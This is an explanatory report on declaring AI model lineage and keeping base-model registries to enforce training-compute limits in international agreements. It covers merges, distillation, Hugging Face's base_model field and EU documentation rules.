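# Declared model lineage and base-model registries as a reporting tool for AI agreements

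## Training limits and models built from other models

A lineage declaration is a developer's statement of where an AI model came from. It names the saved model that training started from, the earlier models that went into the new one, and any models the developer combined to make it. A base-model registry is a shared record of models and their declared parents. Developers already publish partial declarations on Hugging Face, a website for sharing models, and rules in the European Union and China call for some of the same information. No international agreement in force requires any of it.

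The idea of requiring developers to declare a model's lineage comes from a gap in proposals for international limits on AI. Several of these proposals would cap the computation a developer may spend on training a model. A developer could train several models, each below the cap, and then combine them into one whose total training computation exceeds it. Inspectors who checked each training run separately would find no violation.

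### Weights and the models made from them

An AI model of the current kind is a very large mathematical function. Its behaviour depends on its weights, the learned numbers, often hundreds of billions of them, with which it computes an output from an input. Training sets these numbers. A root model, which has no parent, starts with random weights. Software feeds it examples, measures the error in its predictions and nudges the weights in the direction that would have made the error smaller, over and over. Along the way developers save copies of the weights. Each copy is a checkpoint, and a checkpoint is a working model in its own right. The one from which a training run starts is the run's seed checkpoint. (A random seed is something else: it fixes the random numbers that a run uses.)

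Since a checkpoint is a file, anyone who holds it can build on it, and there are several ways of doing so.

To fine-tune a model, a developer loads a checkpoint and continues training it on new data, usually much less than the original training used. This changes many or all of the weights slightly and produces a new model of the same size and layout.

An adapter is a small set of extra numbers that a developer trains without changing the original model's weights. The software adds these numbers to the original weights when the model runs. In low-rank adaptation, a common type, the correction to a 4,096 by 4,096 table of weights is the product of two narrow tables, one 4,096 by 8 and the other 8 by 4,096. The adapter then holds 65,536 numbers where the original table has 16.8 million, and it cannot be used without the original model.

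Quantization stores each weight less precisely, for instance in 4 bits instead of 16. That shrinks the file to about a quarter of its size, and the model behaves much as before. Simple versions involve no training.

A merge combines the weights of two or more models, position by position. If a certain weight is 0.2 in one model, 0.4 in another and 0.9 in a third, a plain average makes it 0.5 in the merge.

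In distillation, a developer trains a new model on an existing model's answers. This copies no weights, and the new model can have a different size and architecture. Its weights have no simple arithmetical relation to the existing model's, even where much of its ability comes from that model.

Averaging three models of 100 billion weights each takes about 3 × 10^11 arithmetic operations. Training one model of that size from scratch can take more than a trillion times as many.

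### Limits counted in operations

Training compute is the total number of floating-point operations, or FLOP, used to train a model. FLOP is the usual unit, and one FLOP is roughly one addition or multiplication. (FLOP/s, operations per second, measures the speed of the hardware.) A common rule of thumb for language models is six operations per weight per token, where a token is a word or a piece of one. Training a model with 100 billion weights on 3.3 trillion tokens therefore takes about 6 × 10^11 × 3.3 × 10^12, or 2 × 10^24 FLOP.

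Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) make the fullest attempt to turn this unit into treaty language in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants a halt to the development of AI far more capable than people, and they drafted the agreement for a coalition led by the United States and China. They would rather limit what models can do, but nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it, so they settle for compute as a proxy. Compute is a practical choice because frontier training needs thousands of expensive, specialized chips, which inspectors can find and count. They estimate that 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, would need a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24.

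Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, also argue that a compute limit applies before a dangerous model exists, while tests of finished models can miss dangers that nobody thought to test for. They concede that a fixed limit allows stronger models over time, because better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given level of ability. On the historical trend that Scher and colleagues cite, that compute falls to about a third of its previous level each year. Al Ramiah and colleagues would have an expert panel revise the limit regularly.

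The proposed ceilings differ by up to a factor of 1,000. Scher and colleagues would forbid training runs above 10^24 FLOP, which is less than the 3 × 10^24 used to train DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from the end of 2024. Al Ramiah and colleagues discuss 10^25 as an initial ceiling. Anthony Aguirre, in *Keep the Future Human* (2023, revised 2025), would start with a hard cap of 10^27.

### Three branches and a merge

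In this invented example, an agreement uses the middle figure and forbids any model with more than 10^25 FLOP of training compute. A developer trains the 100-billion-weight model described above, using 2 × 10^24 FLOP, and saves it as a seed checkpoint. The developer then makes three copies of the checkpoint, trains each on different data using another 4 × 10^24 FLOP per copy, and averages the three resulting models.

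| Model | Compute of its own run (FLOP) | Compute including its ancestors (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Seed checkpoint | 2 × 10^24 | 2 × 10^24 |
| Branch A | 4 × 10^24 | 6 × 10^24 |
| Branch B | 4 × 10^24 | 6 × 10^24 |
| Branch C | 4 × 10^24 | 6 × 10^24 |
| Merge of A, B and C | about 3 × 10^11 | 14 × 10^24 |

Each branch totals 6 × 10^24, which is under the limit of 10 × 10^24. The merged model totals 14 × 10^24, or 40 per cent over the limit, counting the seed checkpoint once and the additional training in each of the three branches once. Adding up the branch totals would give 18 × 10^24, but that counts the seed checkpoint three times. A merge of only two branches would have exactly reached the limit. Each further branch adds 4 × 10^24 to the merged model's total without changing the total of any other branch.

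Averaging weights normally works only among models that share an ancestor, because models that start from different random weights store what they learn in different places. A merged model is also not necessarily as capable as a model trained in a single run with the same total compute.

The procedure need not look unusual from inside a data centre. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) describe a method called compute accounting. The operator keeps a register of what the chips have done, inspectors confirm the entries, and the operator then shows that too few chip-hours remain for a forbidden run. The operator could truthfully record all three branches in such a register as permitted runs. Scher and Thiergart also worry about distributed training, in which several groups of perhaps 5,000 chips jointly carry out one large run.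 One remedy they favour is to restrict the flow of data between the groups, which helps because chips that share a run ordinarily exchange data all the time. But the branches exchange nothing until they are finished, and then the developer only has to bring three files together.

The figure also depends on how the limit is worded. If the limit applies to single runs, the largest figure in the example is 4 × 10^24. If it includes the seed checkpoint, the figure is 6 × 10^24. To reach 14 × 10^24, the limit has to cover all the ancestors of a merge, and the regulator has to know that a merge took place and which models went into it. The European Union already has a rule on how to treat the ancestors of a merge.

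### Lineage in the proposed agreements

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals, some of them full agreements and others studies of how states could verify one. It sorts the proposed measures into 34 categories, some of which bear directly on training runs. Four of the eight proposals include proof of training, a cryptographic way of confirming what a developer ran. Three would have inspectors rerun declared workloads to check the declarations, and four require an authority's approval before training begins. Most of the other categories concern chips, such as where they are, who buys them and how much power they draw.

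Model lineage has no category of its own, but the proposals may still cover it, since the categories are broad and a lineage rule could fall under one of them, such as the reporting of compute use. One entry in Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison of thresholds comes close to the subject. *A Narrow Path*, a 2025 proposal by Miotti and colleagues, requires a developer to have a licence to modify a model in a way that increases its capability, regardless of compute. Such a licence makes sense only if the authority knows which model the developer modified.

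None of the fifteen articles in the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues mentions starting weights, parent models or merges. Before any run above 10^22 FLOP, a state must send the agreement's technical body a report with all the training code, all the training data and an estimate of the total FLOP. The technical body may also request further documents and checkpoints, including the final model. American and Chinese inspectors at the site must approve the run in writing before it starts. An inspector could probably tell from this material that a run begins from an existing checkpoint, because training code normally has a line that loads the starting weights. But that line gives only a file name, which does not establish what model the file contains.

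The omission is a problem because the draft's limits already depend on lineage. Scher and colleagues cap training runs at 10^24 FLOP but set a lower cap of 10^23 for post-training. They define post-training as any run that comes after a model's pre-training (the first, large-scale stage) and any training of a model that predates the agreement. Suppose a developer proposes a run of 4 × 10^23 FLOP. Inspectors may approve it if it starts from random weights, but the draft forbids it if it starts from a model that has finished pre-training. An inspector who does not know what the run starts from cannot tell which cap applies. A run that branches from a checkpoint partway through pre-training is even harder to classify, because the developer can present it as unfinished pre-training.

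Merges appear to fall outside the training limits. Scher and colleagues define a training run as a process that optimizes a model's parameters by gradient-based "or other search/learning methods", and simply averaging models' parameters doesn't optimize anything. A merge that used software to search for the best proportions would be a closer case. Another article restricts research into training methods "specifically optimized to evade the computational thresholds". A plan to branch and merge might well qualify, but no one could apply the article without first learning of the plan.

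Aguirre defines training compute as every computation that could have affected the model, traced back through any earlier models whose output went into it and stopping only where a person has significantly changed the input. By this count, the merge in the example comes to 14 × 10^24 FLOP, and a distilled model's total includes the compute used for the model whose answers trained it. Developers would report only the total, starting with good-faith quarterly estimates, for models above 10^25 FLOP. A regulator could not check from that total which earlier models the developer had counted. A developer who left out two of the merge's three branches would get 6 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below the reporting threshold, and so would file no report.

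Lineage fits most naturally into the study by Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), *Verifying International Agreements on AI*. One of the goals they set for inspectors is to confirm that the models a state declares "were generated as claimed", and inspectors could check a claim about the seed checkpoint once someone has made it. Baker and colleagues cover only work that occupies thousands of chips for months, so the branches might fall within their scope, but the merge, which takes minutes on one machine, would not. They also warn that even solid proof that a model took fewer than a given number of operations leaves open whether the limit achieves its purpose, which closely fits the example.

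Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, an inspector could know the code, data and operation count of all three branches without knowing that they share a parent or that the developer plans to combine them.

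## Which earlier models count as parents

In the invented example, the seed checkpoint is clearly the parent of the three branches, and the branches are clearly the parents of the merge. The parents of many real models are harder to identify. In 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek took a small model from Alibaba's Qwen family and trained it further on answers from its own, much larger model R1. The resulting model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, has one parent or two, depending on whether R1 counts as a parent for supplying training data but no weights. *Every Coin Has Two Sides* (2026), a study of distillation, treats the model as the root of a lineage, with no parents, because the study only required knowing which of its models shared a starting checkpoint.

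### Descent through weights

Under the narrow definition, an earlier model is a parent if its weights went directly into the new one. This happens when training starts from those weights, when a calculation such as averaging combines them with other weights, or when the new model keeps them as one of its parts. Distillation alone does not make the teacher a parent, because the teacher's weights affect the new model only through the teacher's answers.

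Longpre, Akiki and colleagues applied nearly the same rule in *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), when they studied which models people download from Hugging Face. They told their four annotators to mark a model as derived if it took another model's weights and added training, quantization or merging. Sharing an architecture or code did not count. Their scheme includes distillation only as a training method.

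The best argument for the narrow definition is that an inspector who holds both models can check it. *Training Leaves Traces* (2026) tested seven methods of detecting descent on small networks of known ancestry. In 30 pairs, one model descended from the other. Another 22 pairs counted as unrelated, including six in which one model was a distilled student of the other. Four methods that compare weights separated the two groups perfectly, and three of them also did so on GPT-2, an older language model. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) compared 15 published models from Hugging Face with eight candidate parents. Its tool picked the right parent in all 13 cases where the list contained it, and it gave no false positives in the other 107 pairings.

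These tests work because further training usually changes a model's weights only slightly. For *A Model Zoo of Vision Transformers*, Falk, Meynent and colleagues (2025) trained ten image models separately and fine-tuned each in 24 ways. The average distance between a fine-tuned model's weights and its parent's was 325, compared with 2,753 between separately trained models.

The narrow definition is also easy to follow. A developer knows which files the training software loaded, and the list of them is short.

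### Contribution through outputs

Under the broad definition, a parent is any earlier model that contributed to the new model's capability, including models whose outputs served as training data. Aguirre's method of counting compute is based on this idea and traces compute back through earlier models' outputs.

The strongest support for counting a teacher model as a parent comes from the compute requirements of distillation. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025) compares the compute needed to reach a given quality by distillation and by ordinary training. Distillation needs more if the total includes the teacher's training, but often needs less if the teacher already exists and its training is not counted. The saving therefore depends on the compute already used to train the teacher, which a limit that ignores the teacher leaves out.

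Suppose the 100-billion-weight seed checkpoint from the example, which took 2 × 10^24 FLOP to train, generates a trillion tokens of text, and a developer uses them to train a 10-billion-weight model from scratch.

- Training the student takes 6 × 10^10 × 10^12, or 6 × 10^22 FLOP.
- Generating the text takes about two operations per weight per token, or 2 × 10^23 FLOP, which brings the total to 2.6 × 10^23.
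- Adding the teacher's own training brings the total to about 2.3 × 10^24, nearly 40 times the first figure.

Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, argue that developers could use distillation to stay under legal thresholds. In one set of experiments they cite, the best distilled models matched ordinary ones with 60 per cent less compute. MiniMA took a fiftieth of the compute of the Llama 2 model that taught it. Pistillo and Villalobos recommend that regulators allow for up to about a tenfold reduction in compute when they assess a distilled model. In the example, that would raise the student's compute from 6 × 10^22 to as much as 6 × 10^23. The adjustment is crude, but a regulator could apply it without knowing which model was the teacher. China's growing use of distillation could also undercut American limits on chip sales, according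 to Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026).

A model's outputs also provide some evidence of distillation. *Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity* (2026) looked for R1's influence in the answers of two models that DeepSeek had distilled from R1 and twelve that other developers had made by training those two further. On both sets of test questions, all fourteen showed R1's signature when compared with the original Qwen models they descended from. Detecting an undeclared link would be harder, because these were known descendants of a known teacher. Detection also depends heavily on what a test measures. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) examined how small language models internally represent true and false statements, and found no measurable trace of distillation there.

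The main problem with the broad definition is that it has no clear limit. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) treats distillation as the special case of synthetic data in which a stronger model generates the data and the developer wants to transfer that model's capability. Distinguishing distillation from other uses of synthetic data then depends on the developer's intention, which an inspector can't measure. Because the public web now contains a great deal of chatbot text, almost any new language model has also learned something from many older ones.

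The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) take a middle course. They interpret the AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, which presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. Under the guidelines, this total includes the compute used to train any existing weights that a developer merges or builds into a new model. The merge in the example therefore counts as 14 × 10^24 FLOP, which is above the threshold.

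For outputs, the Commission counts the computation used to generate non-public synthetic data, including samples the developer discarded. If a developer generates 100 samples and keeps the best ten, all 100 count. But the developer may leave out the training of a distillation teacher. Public synthetic data is also exempt, because it may be impossible to distinguish from other public data. The student in the example would therefore come to 2.6 × 10^23. Researchers sometimes count computation in a similar way. *When Does Reasoning Help Entity Disambiguation* (2026) adds the operations a teacher performs during distillation to the student's training computation, but leaves out the teacher's training.

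An agreement would do best to use "parent" only for models whose weights were reused and to ask about teacher models separately, because inspectors can check claims about weights fairly well but claims about teachers only in favourable cases.

### Eight hard cases

| Case | Narrow definition | Broad definition |
|---|---|---|
| Distillation from a closed model | Teacher is not a parent | Teacher is a parent |
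| Synthetic data from many models | No parents | Every generator is a parent |
| Borrowed vision encoder, new language model | Encoder is a parent | Encoder is a parent |
| Copied architecture or tokenizer, fresh weights | No parent | No parent |
| Adapter shipped separately | Base model is the parent | Base model is the parent |
| Model deepened by duplicating layers | Original is the parent | Original is the parent |
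| Averaged checkpoints of one run | Same run, no outside parent | Same run, no outside parent |
| Two runs from the same random seed | Neither is a parent | Neither is a parent |

The definitions disagree only when a model receives nothing from another model except its outputs. If the teacher model is closed, the student's developer never has its weights and usually cannot find out how much compute was used to train it. The developer may also have reasons not to declare the teacher. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect over 16 million exchanges with Claude models. Under the broad definition, Claude would be a parent of any models those companies trained on the exchanges, and declaring it would mean admitting the breach.

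The broad definition also produces absurd totals when there are many generators. Suppose a developer collects a thousand short answers from each of ten models that each took 5 × 10^24 FLOP to train. If every generator's training counts in full, those ten thousand answers add 5 × 10^25 FLOP to the new model's total, five times the limit in the example.

Some models have both kinds of ancestor. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* recounts that Meta made the two smallest Llama 3.2 language models by cutting parts out of Llama 3.1 and then applying distillation. These models have a parent under either definition. Google trained two Gemma 2 models on the predictions of a larger teacher, so they have a parent only under the broad definition.

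A vision encoder is a network that converts images into numbers a language model can process. If a developer attaches an existing encoder to a language model trained from random weights, the encoder is a parent of the combined model, but the language model itself has no parent. The Commission's rule on building in existing weights covers this case, and South Korean authorities have already ruled on a similar one. A useful declaration would identify the source of each part, since an encoder is often far smaller than the language model.

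Copying a model's design does not make that model a parent. OpenLLaMA has layers of the same shapes as Meta's Llama, but its developers trained it independently. Reusing a model's tokenizer, the component that splits text into tokens, does not make that model a parent either, because none of its weights are carried over. Even the broad definition should exclude designs, although a good design contributes to capability. The Commission similarly excludes compute that helps only through lessons people have learned, and without some such limit every model would descend from most of the research in the field.

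An adapter runs only on top of its base model, so the running model includes the base, and the base counts as its parent. An inspector needs both the adapter file and the base model file to test this claim.

An earlier model can meet the definition of a parent even when a test can't confirm it. For example, a developer might take a 32-layer model, insert second copies of 16 of its layers and train the resulting 48-layer model further. All the new model's starting weights come from the original. Pistillo and Villalobos treat such expansion as another loophole and say it reduces training compute by 20 to 76 per cent. The tool by Bin Adil and Aamir can't confirm the parentage, because it compares models layer by layer and skips that comparison when the numbers of layers differ.

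Two training runs with the same architecture and random seed can start from identical random weights. Neither run's weights went into the other, and the shared starting point contains no training, so there is no earlier compute to add. But Bin Adil and Aamir cite a method called SeedPrints that finds traces of the initial random numbers after training, and an inspector could mistake these traces for evidence that one model descends from the other. The perfect scores in *Training Leaves Traces* do not rule out this mistake, because its independently trained models all used different random seeds.

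### When averaging counts as a merge

Averaging checkpoints from a single training run fits the usual description of a merge, but it is ordinary practice. Falk and colleagues averaged the weights from the last five passes through the training data and generally got a more accurate model than the best of the five. Some training software updates a running average of the weights at every step. If each update counted as a merge, the developer would have to declare 500,000 merges for a run of 500,000 steps, and the one that mattered would be hard to find.

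The definition therefore needs a lower bound, which can be based on the compute count. A combination counts as a merge only if at least two of its models each had some training that the other lacked. The checkpoint at step 100,000 has had all the training of the checkpoint at step 90,000, so averaging them adds no compute to the run's total and is not a merge. Combining branches A and B is a merge, because each had 4 × 10^24 FLOP of training that the other did not. This rule does not depend on what the developer calls a run, so a developer could not avoid it by describing three branches as one run.

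Small experiments also need an exemption. Researchers often fine-tune one model several times with slightly different settings and average the results. When Falk and colleagues did this, varying the random seed sometimes helped, but varying other settings almost always reduced accuracy. An agreement could ignore a merge if the separate training behind it came to less than, say, 10^22 FLOP, the level above which Scher and colleagues would require a report on a training run. This limit would have to apply to the total across all branches. Otherwise, a developer could merge 400 branches of just under 10^22 FLOP each and combine almost 4 × 10^24 FLOP of training without declaring anything.

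### When a modified model becomes a new model

A registry also needs a rule for when a changed model gets its own entry. The European Commission treats everything a developer does to a model after the start of its large pre-training run as part of the same model's life, including distillation, quantization and merging. By that rule, the seed checkpoint, the branches and the merge are all one model. This matters little for the Commission's compute count, which is cumulative, but a lineage graph drawn this way would show a single entry and no record of which version came from which. Under the Commission's *General FAQ*, someone else who modifies the model takes on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute.

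*A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models*, by Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues (2025), proposes measuring how far the model's behaviour has changed. They wrote it for the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's scientific service, but it does not state the Commission's position. Their preferred method uses tests to place each model at a level in four cognitive domains and adds up the differences between the two models. With invented scores, a model that goes from (3, 2, 4, 3) to (3, 3, 4, 5) has moved by 0 + 1 + 0 + 2 = 3. A model that moved further than a set threshold would count as new. They chose the sum because successive changes in the same direction accumulate, so two such updates of 2 each leave the model 4 away from the original.

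They also consider a comparison question by question, called Chance Adjusted Probability Agreement, or CAPA. It uses the probabilities that each model assigns to the options in multiple-choice tests:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Expected agreement is the agreement two independent models of the same accuracy would reach by chance. If the observed agreement is 0.8 and the expected agreement is 0.5, κ is 0.6. Independent models score about 0, and models that always choose the same option with full confidence score 1.

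The two measures can give different results. A modified model may get different questions right while its overall levels stay the same. It may also improve sharply on questions just above a certain difficulty and answer the easier ones as before, which raises its level but leaves most of its answers unchanged. Pacchiardi and colleagues favour the levels because the AI Act defines general-purpose models by the breadth of what they can do.

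Since thorough testing is a burden, the paper also looks at quantities that might predict the change, such as compute, money and the amount of data. It concludes that regulators cannot rely on any of these without experiments. Low-rank adaptation takes less compute than full fine-tuning, so the same amount of compute can produce different amounts of change. Adding a skill is much harder than removing one. Quantization can alter behaviour, but a measure of training compute would miss it. The paper outlines how to run the experiments, for instance by quantizing several models to 8, 6 and 4 bits and measuring how far their levels shift, but it does not carry any out. It also leaves every threshold to policymakers.

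Pistillo and Villalobos would count fine-tuning towards a legal threshold once it exceeds 15 per cent of the original training compute. They reason that the smallest reliably detectable improvement is a 2 per cent fall in the model's prediction error. Under a published scaling law, that requires 0.98^(−1/0.15) = 1.144 times the original compute, or 14.4 per cent more. The law describes general training, and they acknowledge exceptions, including a method that greatly improved results with 0.1 to 1 per cent of the original compute. A behavioural test could catch such a case.

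For an agreement that limits training, compute still has the advantage that inspectors can estimate it in advance. Behaviour also cannot settle parentage, since unrelated models may have the same levels and a heavily retrained model still descends from its parent. But a compute test has to include the training that a merge brings in from other models. In the example, averaging branch A with branches B and C takes almost no compute, so a test that counted only this step would class the merge as branch A with a trivial change. Branches B and C also contribute 8 × 10^24 FLOP of training, or 133 per cent of branch A's total, and a test that included this would class the merge as a new model.

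## Parent-model declarations already in use

Hugging Face, the European Union and China all have some system for declaring parent models. Hugging Face wants people to find related models, the European Union wants companies to understand the models they build on, and China wants to control which models serve its public. None of them designed its system to enforce a limit on training, and their aims explain much of what the declarations leave out.

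### The base_model field on Hugging Face

Every model on Hugging Face has a repository, a folder that holds the weights and a description known as the model card. The card begins with a block of labelled entries in YAML, a plain-text format, which can include `base_model`. According to Hugging Face's guide, *Model Cards*, a developer can enter one identifier or a list of them in this field. Each identifier consists of an account name and a model name, such as HuggingFaceH4/zephyr-7b-beta.

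The site recognises four relations between a model and its parent: finetune, adapter, merge and quantized. Its software infers the relation, but the developer can also set it by hand in a second entry, `base_model_relation`. The guide's example of a merge has two parents. With the relation set by hand, the entry would look like this:

```yaml
base_model:
- Endevor/InfinityRP-v1-7B
- l3utterfly/mistral-7b-v0.1-layla-v4
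base_model_relation: merge
```

The site builds a family tree from these entries. The merge's page links to its two parents, and visitors to a parent's page can find the merge among the models derived from it. Only the child's developer declares the link. The parent's developer does not have to confirm it and may not know about it.

To trace a model's ancestry further back, a reader follows the `base_model` entry on each parent's page until reaching a card without one. That model may be a root model, or its developer may have left the entry out, as many do. The format has no way to declare that a model has no parent.

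The four relations also leave out some hard cases. If a developer attaches someone else's vision encoder to a language model, the result has two parents, but their weights have not been averaged. The site has no label for a borrowed part like this, or for distillation. A developer who wanted to credit a teacher model in this field would have to list it as the parent of a fine-tune, which would mislead anyone using the narrow definition.

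Another entry, `new_version`, links a model to its successor so that users can find the latest version. In the guide's example, version 3 of a model called Layla links to version 4, which is also one of the parents in the merge above. Version 4 may have started from version 3's weights or from something else, so the link is not a statement of descent, though it looks like one.

Suppose the developer in the three-branch example published all five models on Hugging Face and filled in every card correctly. A regulator could see that the merge came from branches A, B and C, and that all three came from the same seed checkpoint. The regulator would then know to count the seed checkpoint's compute once, not three times. But the regulator could not calculate the figure of 14 × 10^24 FLOP, because the declaration does not include training compute. It also omits the merge proportions and the dates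 of the training runs. Developers can list their training datasets and estimated carbon emissions elsewhere on the card, but neither gives a reliable figure for compute.

The identifier is also unreliable because it points to a repository, and the owner can later replace the weights stored there. Citing a hash of the weights would solve this problem. A hash is a short string computed from a file's contents, and it changes if even one weight changes. Hugging Face already computes hashes for the large files it stores, but developers do not have to cite one when they declare a parent model.

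Developers can leave the entry out or edit it at any time. The site keeps a history of each repository, so an inspector could normally find an earlier version of the card. However, an owner can delete the repository and start again. A developer who publishes the merge but keeps the branches private has no public identifiers to enter for those branches.

### What merging software records

Many programs that work with Hugging Face add metadata to a model's card when a developer uploads the model, so whether a merged model's card lists its parents depends partly on the merging software.

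Users of mergekit, a widely used program for merging models, write a short recipe for each merge. An example from the cloud company Spheron combines two fine-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights, one trained to use tools and the other for tone. The recipe lists both models, the layers to take from each, the merging method and the proportions, which is much more than the Hugging Face field holds.

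The proportions in such a recipe can vary by layer and by type of weight. Spheron's example uses spherical interpolation, which blends two tables of weights according to a value *t*, from the first model at *t* = 0 to the second at *t* = 1. For the attention parts of the network, which relate tokens to one another, the recipe sets *t* to 0, 0.5, 0.3, 0.7 and 1 at five points from the first layer to the last. For the parts that process each token separately, the values are 1, 0.5, 0.7, 0.3 and 0. Everything else gets 0.5. The first layer therefore takes its attention weights entirely from the tool-use model and its per-token processing weights entirely from the tone model. Both series average 0.5, so a declaration of "half each" would be true on average, but nobody could reproduce the merge from it.

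The recipe has its own `base_model` entry, which names the model that the merge method uses as its reference point, in this case the tool-use version. Both versions descend from Llama 3.1 and are parents of the merge, so a developer who copied the recipe's entry into the Hugging Face card would leave out a parent.

Mergekit can prevent that mistake because, by default, it writes a draft card that lists the parents in the `base_model` field and includes the recipe. However, its published code adds only parents it can find on Hugging Face, so the field omits private files merged from a local disk, as in the three-branch example. The developer can also edit the draft before uploading it.

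### The European documentation form

The European Union's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose AI models to document their models. A provider is a company or person that develops such a model, or has someone else develop it, and puts it on the market under its own name. Providers can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice, which comes with a standard form.

The European Commission's *Model Documentation Form* has an entry for "Model dependencies". If a provider made its model by modifying or fine-tuning one or more general-purpose models already on the market, it lists their names and, where a model has several versions, the version used. Otherwise it must write "N/A", which avoids the ambiguity of the blank field on Hugging Face.

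The provider gives any available evidence of where the model comes from, such as a hash of the files or the web address of a hosted service, in a separate entry called "Model authenticity". This evidence identifies the new model. The entry for dependencies requires only names, so a reader cannot be sure which file the provider started from.

Other entries on the form also cover lineage. The sample answer for the training process opens with a model that starts from random weights, so a provider who followed it would state whether the model is a root model. Under data collection, the provider describes any models used to generate synthetic data. The provider prepares different levels of detail for the AI Office (the Commission's supervisor for these models), national authorities, and companies that build products on the model.

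| Entry | AI Office | National authorities | Companies building on the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model dependencies | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Model authenticity | Yes | Yes | No |
| Training process | Yes | Yes | No |
| Models that generated synthetic data | Yes | Yes | No |
| Training compute | Two significant figures | Order of magnitude | No |
| Training time | Days and chip-days | Broad range | No |

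Companies building on the model receive their share of the information without asking, but authorities must request it. Under the European Commission's *Transparency Chapter*, the part of the code containing the form, the AI Office must state the legal basis and purpose of each request and may ask only for the entries strictly necessary for its task. National authorities make their requests through the AI Office. Recipients must keep the information confidential. Providers keep old versions of the documentation for ten years after the model goes on the market, and the code encourages but does not require them to publish any of it.

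Providers send some documents to the AI Office on their own initiative. The list on the European Commission's web page *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* includes notifications of the largest models, reports of serious incidents and risk documents, but not the documentation form. The European Union therefore has no central registry of parent models. Companies keep the forms themselves, and the AI Office can request entries from them.

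For an agreement on training limits, the most important words on the form are "previously placed on the market", because they make it better at recording reuse between companies than reuse within one. In the three-branch example, the developer never released the seed checkpoint or the branches, so it could truthfully write "N/A" for the merge. Releasing the seed checkpoint first might not change the answer, because the Commission treats a provider's own later versions as the same model, and a model probably cannot depend on itself. A different company that merged three published models would have to list all three if it counted as a provider.

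### The public training summary

All providers of general-purpose AI models, including those that release their models as open source, must by law publish a summary of their training content. The European Commission's *Template for the Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* has a line for dependencies, where providers name any general-purpose model on the EU market that they modified and link to its summary if there is one.

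A reader could follow these links from child to parent much as on Hugging Face, except that here the declaration is compulsory. The chain will have gaps for some time because providers of models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. It also stops at any parent that was never on the EU market.

The template covers teacher models separately. A provider that trained directly on another model's outputs names the general-purpose models that generated the data, if they are on the market, and links to their summaries. For DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, the Qwen model would go under dependencies and R1 under synthetic data. An agreement could copy this arrangement to record both kinds of ancestor and keep them distinct.

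The section on synthetic data has exceptions, though. A provider that downloads a public dataset of chatbot answers reports it under public datasets, where it does not have to name the chatbot. The section also doesn't cover using a model to clean or label data. For its own unreleased teacher models, the provider gives "information", which includes a general description of the teacher's training data where that is known and necessary. The purpose is mainly to help copyright holders find out whether someone used their work, and for that the teacher's training data matters more than its name or compute.

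### How the European rules count inherited compute

The three-branch merge counts as 1.4 × 10^25 FLOP under European rules because paragraph 121 of the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines includes the compute used to produce merged or reused weights. This exceeds the 10^25 FLOP threshold above which the law presumes that a model carries "systemic risk". Providers of such models have extra duties to assess and reduce the risks.

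The provider calculates this total itself. It should estimate the total before its large pre-training run begins, track it afterwards, and notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that the model has passed or will pass the threshold. Under the guidelines, the notification should cover, in particular, the estimated compute to two significant figures and the method of estimation. The guidelines do not list the parents' names among these items, so a notification for the merge could give 1.4 × 10^25 FLOP without mentioning the three branches.

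The Commission would need the names to detect an omitted branch. The guidelines allow an error of up to 30 per cent of the reported figure. For example, if the true total is 14 × 10^24, the lowest acceptable estimate is (14 / 1.3) × 10^24, or about 10.8 × 10^24, which is still above the threshold. But if the provider leaves out branch C, the sum is exactly 10 × 10^24, which is not above the threshold, so the provider would send no notification. The error is 40 per cent of the calculated figure, above the allowance, but the Commission could discover it only by learning that branch C exists.

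Providers who build on other people's models also need to know how much compute was used to train each one, and the developer may not have published that figure. Providers can estimate it from the number of weights and training tokens, or from the number of chips and the hours they ran. Both estimates require them to first identify the model.

Under the guidelines' indicative test, a modifier becomes a provider if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. This test depends even more directly on the parent. A modifier who does not know the original's compute and cannot estimate it uses a third of 10^25 FLOP instead if the original has systemic risk, and a third of 10^23 FLOP if it does not. The second figure is based on the level above which the Commission generally considers a model to be general-purpose.

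Suppose a company spends 3 × 10^23 FLOP on fine-tuning another developer's model. Whether it becomes a provider depends on which model that was:

| Original model | One-third threshold (FLOP) | Does the company become a provider? |
|---|---|---|
| Trained with 2 × 10^24 FLOP | 6.7 × 10^23 | No |
| Trained with 6 × 10^23 FLOP | 2 × 10^23 | Yes |
| Compute unknown, systemic risk | 3.3 × 10^24 | No |
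| Compute unknown, no systemic risk | 3.3 × 10^22 | Yes |

The first and last rows could describe the same model. If the original developer keeps its compute secret and the company modifying the model can't estimate it, the threshold falls to a twentieth of what it would otherwise be. This gives modifiers a useful reason to find out about their parent models, but it also makes their duties depend on whether the original developer discloses its compute.

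The rule can miss a series of small modifications. If three companies modify the seed checkpoint in turn, and each adds 30 per cent to the compute of the model it received, the final model has 1.3 × 1.3 × 1.3, or about 2.2, times the seed checkpoint's compute. Whether any of the companies becomes a provider depends on whether "the original model" means the first model in the series or the immediate parent, which the guidelines do not specify.

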